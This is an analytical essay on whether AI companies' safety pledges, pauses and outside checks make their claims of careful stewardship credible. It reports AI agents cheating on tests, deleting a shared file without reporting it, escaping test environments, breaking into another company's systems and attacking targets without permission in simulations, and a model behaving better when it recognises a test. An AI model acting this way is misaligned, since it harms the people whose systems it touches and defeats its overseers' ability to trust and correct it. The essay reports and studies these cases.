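Companies can object that a firm meeting all eight conditions would soon stop being a leading firm. Inspectors might leak its secrets, and investors might refuse to finance a company they couldn't control. Above all, its rivals would overtake it whenever it stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that they may soon need to slow down, but that any company doing so alone would lose too much. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic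 has argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Anthropic wants several leading companies, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

Competition can stop a costly signal from working. In the earlier example, the longer delay costs the careful firm 6 and earns it trust worth 8. If rivals also take customers worth 5 from any firm that waits, the delay costs the careful firm 11, so neither firm delays. The public then can't tell which firm is more careful.

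The objection is weaker for some conditions than for others. Until a stopping rule applies, a company gives up little by publishing it and naming a judge. Inspection risks exposing some secrets, but companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers. A company can also fall behind and stay in business. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a company that pauses keeps earning money from what it has already built. In one of the model's stable outcomes, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe, then gives up some of its lead by waiting until safety research or its rival catches up. This works only if the danger is high enough to frighten both companies, and a real company with large debts may be unable to wait.

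Companies can also reduce the risk of being the only one to stop. Schelling imagines two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but who don't trust each other. They can take turns giving small amounts, so neither risks more than one small gift. AI companies could similarly slow down in short stages, with each company continuing only if the others do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives slight support to this idea, since its participants' safety choices depended partly on what had happened in earlier rounds. That result came from exploratory analysis, after the experiment's two preregistered predictions failed.

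If the objection is right after all, and no firm could meet the necessary conditions and survive, the public would have no good reason to believe any firm's stewardship claim in full. Being unable to meet the conditions would not make a firm's promise more credible. The objection would also undermine premise 6, because a firm that could not survive holding back is unlikely to hold back when safety requires it, however sincere its managers are.

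Such a firm could still make the smaller claim that it is as careful as competition allows and somewhat more careful than its rivals. That might be true, and the extra care might be worth having. But if competition prevents the firm from doing more, it should want a rule that makes every company wait. The public would then depend much less on knowing which firm was careful. To be credible, the firm would also have to support binding laws, because if it says it can't stop alone and opposes making everyone stop, it leaves the public no way to get the restraint it promises.

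## Whether AI companies have kept costly safety promises

Anthropic came closer than any other AI company to having a good stopping rule. It withdrew the rule in February 2026, before the rule had ever forced it to pause.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from September 2023, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

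Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to contain the pledge, was more exact. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed this security, Anthropic would "pause training" until the security was ready. If even temporary measures could not make a finished model safe enough, the company would withdraw it from use or delete it.

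Anthropic's stopping rule was much better than anything DuPont or PMI published, because it had a date, described a danger and named an activity that would stop. But Anthropic's chief executive and another employee decided whether the company had met the standard, and Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for the most dangerous models.

Anthropic had also put an exception in a footnote. If another developer passed one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. Williams and Freund report that the exception in the first version was much narrower, covering an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, which made its pledge firm only while its rivals were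 careful too.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will adopt whatever others do from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them.

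In both situations, a delay is unlikely to let a careless rival take the lead. But Anthropic has not promised to wait if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation its stewardship claim is about.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that no company could provide some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, has judged that stopping the most capable state attackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Governments had done little to help. Williams and Freund report that another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger level, because admitting it could mean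 very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. That fairly describes the later versions, but it reads too much into the emergency clause in the first. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic had clearly presented the policy as unconditional and could have stated the condition directly. The layout of the 2025 version supports the commenter, because the first sentence calls the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, while the exception is in a footnote on page 13. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the broken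 promises when making important decisions.

Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep, and they point out that the retreat did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But they also think the company gave up something useful, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports instead, and it could conclude in one that the risk is unacceptably high and still release the model. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would get the same reaction as a pause.

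Amodei made a new promise in November 2026, writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Like DuPont's pledge of 1975, this promise lets the company decide what evidence would be enough to make it stop. It is a weaker stopping rule than the one Anthropic had in 2025.

Version 3.0 also introduced a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets and "not hard commitments". It has met several, including one to build a system that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did so in October 2026, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic judged its own result and could reach the goal without slowing down.

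Another goal, which Anthropic had met by April 2026, was an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Some business customers want zero data retention, meaning that an AI company stores neither their requests nor the model's answers. Stored records help a company catch people who misuse its models. If a company broke a promise of zero retention to its customers in order to catch misuse, it might make the public safer, so this would not count against premise 6, but dropping a plan to keep records because customers complained would.

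### The promise not to push the frontier

A critic made the fullest case against Anthropic's promises in a 2025 post, before the company dropped the pledge to pause. The post begins by saying that Amodei gave early investors and prospective employees the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, a promise the company seems never to have published. Two investors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former FTX executive Nishad Singh, took this as a commitment. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build the most capable models for research but release only its second-best ones. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier.

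Some employees have answered that holding back was a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. Without a written promise, nobody can settle this. But three people understood much the same thing, so they probably did not all mishear. Anthropic's early conduct also fits their accounts. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the market. Anthropic probably did have a policy of staying behind, whether or not it promised to keep it. Because the policy was never public, the company could drop it without explaining why.

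The critic also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the published versions largely support this. In the first version, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause. By 2025 it still promised to prepare procedures for pausing and to tell staff that pauses might happen, but it had dropped the promise about finances without mentioning the removal in its change log. That promise was probably the most important part for premise 6, since a company that hasn't prepared its finances for a pause will find it much harder to accept one.

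Anthropic had also promised to define its tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. The critic says this promise disappeared in October 2024. The change log lists many revisions for that month, but the decision to drop the promise appears only under March 2025.

Anthropic made a third change in May 2025, about a week before it released the first model that needed its stricter security. It decided that this security did not have to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model. Anthropic did record this change, and argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to match the security it had managed to build.

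The critic was also right that Anthropic had asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it and not to reveal that the agreements existed. After others exposed this in 2024, a co-founder said the company was removing such terms and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear". Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his had been quite explicit. In its current policy, Anthropic promises not to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

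The most damaging charge is that Anthropic's leaders pay little attention to the policy when they make decisions. The charge comes from unnamed people familiar with their thinking, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic says it developed its biological weapons filters to comply with the policy, which is some evidence against the charge because the filters cost money to run.

### OpenAI's computing power and Google's weapons ban

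In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. Less than a year later both leaders of the research team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research teams.

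OpenAI's promise was better than most because it gave a percentage, but it set no schedule. OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver, so it could put the team off each month without clearly breaking its word. The promise has also become easier to keep. OpenAI has far more computing power now than in 2023, so a fifth of what it had then would be a small part of its current total.

OpenAI would have to give up much more to honour a clause in its 2018 Charter. The clause commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests a trigger of a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI has continued to compete with all its rivals. It can say that none has met the conditions, because it decides which rivals are value-aligned. Zarkesh's point about Anthropic, that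 a company with a better opinion of its competitors would have less reason to race them, also applies to OpenAI.

Google's promise had no such loophole. After thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, the company said in 2018 that it would not build weapons or technology for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed these bans in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning its own limits. Hassabis and Manyika had a case, since a democracy may need good weapons, but that was also true in 2018. The difference by 2025 was that competition had grown and Google had more to lose by staying out of military work.

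### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic faced a similar choice a year later and chose differently. In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and refused to proceed without them. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on military systems.

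Courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and a parallel designation made under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

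Anthropic's refusal to sign the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence that it will accept a large loss on principle. The Pentagon had threatened the designation beforehand, so Anthropic knew that it was risking more than one contract, and a careless company would probably have signed. But the refusal also gained Anthropic admirers, including some of the researchers it wants to hire, and it may have expected to win in court. The refusal shows that Anthropic will refuse to sell its models for certain uses, but not that it is willing to build them more slowly. It dropped its pledge to pause in the same week.

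### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic also held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

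A careless company would have had some of the same reasons to wait. A thief who copied the model would be stealing Anthropic's most valuable property. Customers also dislike models that ignore instructions, and models from several companies, including Anthropic, had escaped from their test environments that summer. The risk of lawsuits alone might justify a few weeks' work.

Announcing a delay may also help a company's reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which is some $70 billion for a company worth about $1 trillion. The delay may not explain the whole rise, because rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had been circulating that weekend. But if investors reward a delay, a careless company has a motive to announce one too.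 Anthropic at least did not use the delay to sell its first shares, since it had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another thought that such a public pretence would tempt an employee to expose it. Anthropic could answer the question by letting an outsider compare the old training schedule with the new one and publish the result.

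Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He is more impressed by a measure that got less attention, Anthropic's plan to experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that AI would become able to do all of that research about two weeks later than it otherwise would. A company in a hurry would find these repeated waits much harder to copy than a single late start.

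The transfer of staff is also better evidence than the delay. In recent months Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from building models to alignment, security and monitoring, and it is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. This is an installment cost, because the company gives up their work on capabilities for as long as they stay in the new roles. Outsiders could ask in a year how many have gone back. Anthropic still gets some of the benefit, since better security and better-behaved models help it sell its products.

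### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused more of its work than Anthropic did, but for less time. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures. The first came after its agents broke into another company's systems in July, and the second after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A careless company might well have stopped too, because agents that escape can damage their owner's computers and bring lawsuits. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of care if Amodei is right that nothing had gone wrong, but OpenAI's pauses are easier to believe in because everyone could see why it needed them.

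OpenAI also scrapped a model, Astra 6.1. Giving up a finished model would be a larger sacrifice than an 11-day pause if customers would have bought it. But even a careless company would scrap a model that worked badly or that it could not trust with customers' systems. Outsiders would need to see the test results and know what OpenAI expected to earn from the model to judge whether scrapping it was a sacrifice.

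Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term setback, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes constrained by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see. This assessment is fair, and it applies to OpenAI too.

### Which promises gave way

Most of the promises that AI companies abandoned could have let a rival get ahead. Anthropic stopped staying behind the frontier and later dropped its pledge to pause, and Google dropped its ban on weapons. Leaders at both companies cited the danger of falling behind when they explained the end of the pledge and the ban. At OpenAI, the safety team competed with the company's new products for the same computers and lost.

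The companies also tended to change their promises before they became binding. Anthropic rewrote its policy before its models became dangerous enough to require the most demanding safeguards. A promise can have effects before that point, and Anthropic's led it to build better filters. But a promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it when the most demanding requirements are about to apply.

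Anthropic has kept promises it could keep while still competing, such as those on filters and published safety goals. It also held to its limits on military use under heavy pressure from a customer, but this did not require it to let a competitor overtake it.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 comes closest to the restraint that premise 6 requires. To its credit, Anthropic waited although no earlier promise obliged it to. But it chose when to delay and for how long, and it could expect to remain among the leaders after only six weeks. No leading AI company is known to have stopped while a less careful rival passed it, and Anthropic dropped its promise to do so in February 2026.

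## Whether outsiders can check and restrain AI companies

Since a company can withdraw its promises, the public needs other reasons to trust it. Outsiders could measure how safe its models are, inspect its work, bind it by law, or hold powers that its owners can't take away. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each allow some of these checks.

### Which models cheat least

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the companies that build them (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the results of tests that Gray Swan writes and runs itself.

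*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of how often AI agents cheat, for example by fooling the scoring system instead of doing the job. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

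| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These results support premise 2 for Anthropic only if a company like xAI would take its place, because Anthropic has no advantage over OpenAI on this test. The scores of Google's three models also vary far more than those of the three companies' best models, so one model's score is weak evidence of how careful its maker is in general.

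OpenAI also did better than Google on a more serious danger, biological weapons. Attackers seeking help with them got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 2.9 percent of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 6.2 percent.

A low cheating rate may partly mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to cheat, and it did so in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they are a reason not to assume that a model behaves as well at work as it does in a test.

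Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train on them, but this also makes the results harder for other researchers to check. OpenAI got the best score, and one of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but other testers should try to reproduce them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported less flattering results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests AISI ran before the model's release, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In simulated security exercises, the model attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and did so more often than two of its predecessors. A company can therefore lead on one measure of safety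 while getting worse on another.

Ratings of whole companies are broader but rely more on what the companies publish. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for slower AI development. Its expert panel grades companies on areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies received grades around D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control.

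The index supports a modest version of premise 2, that the three leading companies take more visible precautions than the rest. It can't show whether they follow their own policies under pressure. A company that writes a good framework and ignores it could score better than one that takes care but publishes little. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, so neither can use its grade to argue that it must stay ahead of the other.

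### What METR may see and publish

Embedded evaluators could find out what a company does in private. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them and said they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

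A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work under this arrangement. METR sent six people, and Anthropic gave them desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Anthropic gave METR less freedom in an earlier review of how the company's models might misbehave in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on an internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it didn't do so or remove anything. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still redact confidential information.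 METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether the findings depend on it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR is too close to the people it inspects. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit.

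Critics are right that METR lacks the power of a bank supervisor, who works for a government that can punish the bank. METR can only publish its findings. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to reconcile with its work. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small, poorly designed staff survey. Critics can still reasonably ask what would happen if METR's findings threatened a major product.

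### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

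METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with a clear measure of success about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be working only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

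*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers could not tell from it how close to a factor of 2 Anthropic thought the speedup was.

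The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway, but the sequence is what one would expect to see if inspection were effective.

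But the public can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If premise 5 matters, that is a good reason, since details of how AI speeds up research could help every competitor go faster. Those details are also valuable trade secrets, so withholding them serves Anthropic's commercial interests too. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

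Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An evaluator that publishes only a verdict is therefore asking people to trust its judgement on open scientific questions. If it also publishes the evidence, outside scientists can dispute the verdict, and everyone can see which evaluators are too friendly to the companies.

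Cotra adds that competitors learn about one another's safety work mostly from public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. Redactions can therefore also weaken the standard-setting effect. Anthropic has to choose between publishing enough for rivals to copy its precautions and withholding what would help them race. An outside body making this choice would have no trade secrets of its own to protect.

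### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI has published its models' pretraining loss, which AI companies usually keep secret. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For example, the loss on a word is 2 bits if the model gave the correct word a 25 percent chance, and 1 bit if it gave it a 50 percent chance. Researchers average this over a large sample of text, and a lower average generally means a more capable model.

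Companies could use the figures to pace AI development by agreeing on how far the loss may fall each year. Rivals can also see from the figures how far ahead OpenAI is, which should make mutual restraint easier if Fudenberg and Koh's model is right.

But outsiders can compare two companies' losses only if both test their models on the same text and count words in the same way. Companies also add many abilities after pretraining, through methods such as reinforcement learning, and this need not lower the loss. A company could therefore stay within a limit on pretraining loss and still make its models much more capable and more dangerous. The figures also contain no information about safety. OpenAI would need to let someone verify them before rivals could rely on them in an agreement.

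### California's two bills

The companies' records on legislation are easier to check than their intentions, because they had to take positions on particular bills. In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

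Anthropic asked legislators to remove several provisions from the bill, including the state's power to punish poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic was more supportive than its main rivals, but it had first helped to weaken the bill and never quite endorsed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

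A milder successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and Google did not endorse the bill. Supporting SB 53 was easy for Anthropic because it already did most of what the law requires. Still, the law would stop future managers from abandoning those practices unnoticed.

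In 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state AI laws, while Amodei publicly fought an attempt to override them without federal rules to replace them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which has campaigned against a supporter of state AI laws. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's own request to the government.

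### Amodei's proposals for federal law

In June 2026, Amodei called for a power to block dangerous AI as one part of Anthropic's proposed federal rules. Anthropic (2026) wanted governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, hire outside evaluators and disclose incidents. Axios reported that Amodei said President Trump's executive order on AI did not go far enough and that testing should be compulsory. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic accepted that federal law might override state law, but only on the specific safety matters that the federal law covered.

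The Decoder reports that the evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies, and that a rating and assignment system would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. These rules would be stricter than Anthropic's current arrangement, in which the company itself chose METR.

Amodei went further in November, setting out five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, which would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can send METR away. The fourth principle is a speed limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The fifth is to pace the frontier as a whole.

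Critics suspect that a leading company asks for rules that suit it. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and was reportedly ready to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. A general slowdown would help it stay ahead, and compulsory audits are a smaller burden for a trillion-dollar company than for a new one. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

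The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic almost no harm. There may be good security reasons for the bills, but supporting them is not evidence of restraint. By contrast, a waiting period that applied only to models beyond the existing frontier would slow the leader most and give others time to catch up. The main duties in SB 53 don't apply to companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so Anthropic's support for that law doesn't look like an attempt to crush small rivals.

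Amodei's position on liability is the most convincing. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation as a shield would ask for that protection. But he would hold companies liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is less than the strict punishment Karpf wants.

### Voluntary accords and the limits of domestic rules

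Governments have so far asked for less than Amodei proposes. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 and that Google did not. The call's signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A careless company could sign either agreement without changing much, so the signatures, and Google's absence from the Paris Call, are weak evidence of how careful these companies are.

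The AI Futures Project thinks that even Amodei's full programme would not be enough. Lifland supports the first three principles and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. He expects disputes over these decisions because the science of risk assessment is so poor, but prefers that to trusting companies to judge the risks of their own work. His main disagreement is about time. In the project's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period, introduced in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

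Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed. Amodei opposes a pause. He thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well, and that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

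The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long it will take to learn to control AI far more capable than people, which nobody knows. If a year or two is enough, a domestic law could provide most of the safety that a company making a stewardship claim promises. If Lifland is right, neither an American company leading carefully nor the American government acting alone can provide it.

### Who can overrule the owners

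All three companies have owners who expect a profit. Anthropic's main protection against pressure from them is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed this power to grow until they could elect a majority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit.

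Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a safeguard in case the experimental structure went wrong, which is reasonable, since unaccountable trustees could also make serious mistakes. But shareholders would be most likely to use this power when the Trust was keeping them from making a great deal of money. The trustees did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, although they may have agreed with the decision.

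The stock market listing of November 2026 could strengthen this pressure, because investors who bought shares for profit can now sell them as soon as they dislike a decision. The listing also benefits the public, because Anthropic made its statement about its safety threshold in a filing to the securities regulator. A company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, but not for an optimistic blog post.

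OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is now a business controlled by one. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the company and could appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee can block a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated some of these terms, including a rule that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. On paper this arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's Trust, because OpenAI's investors have no similar right to vote the foundation's powers away.

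But almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely overseeing themselves. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation also has a financial stake in the company it oversees. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

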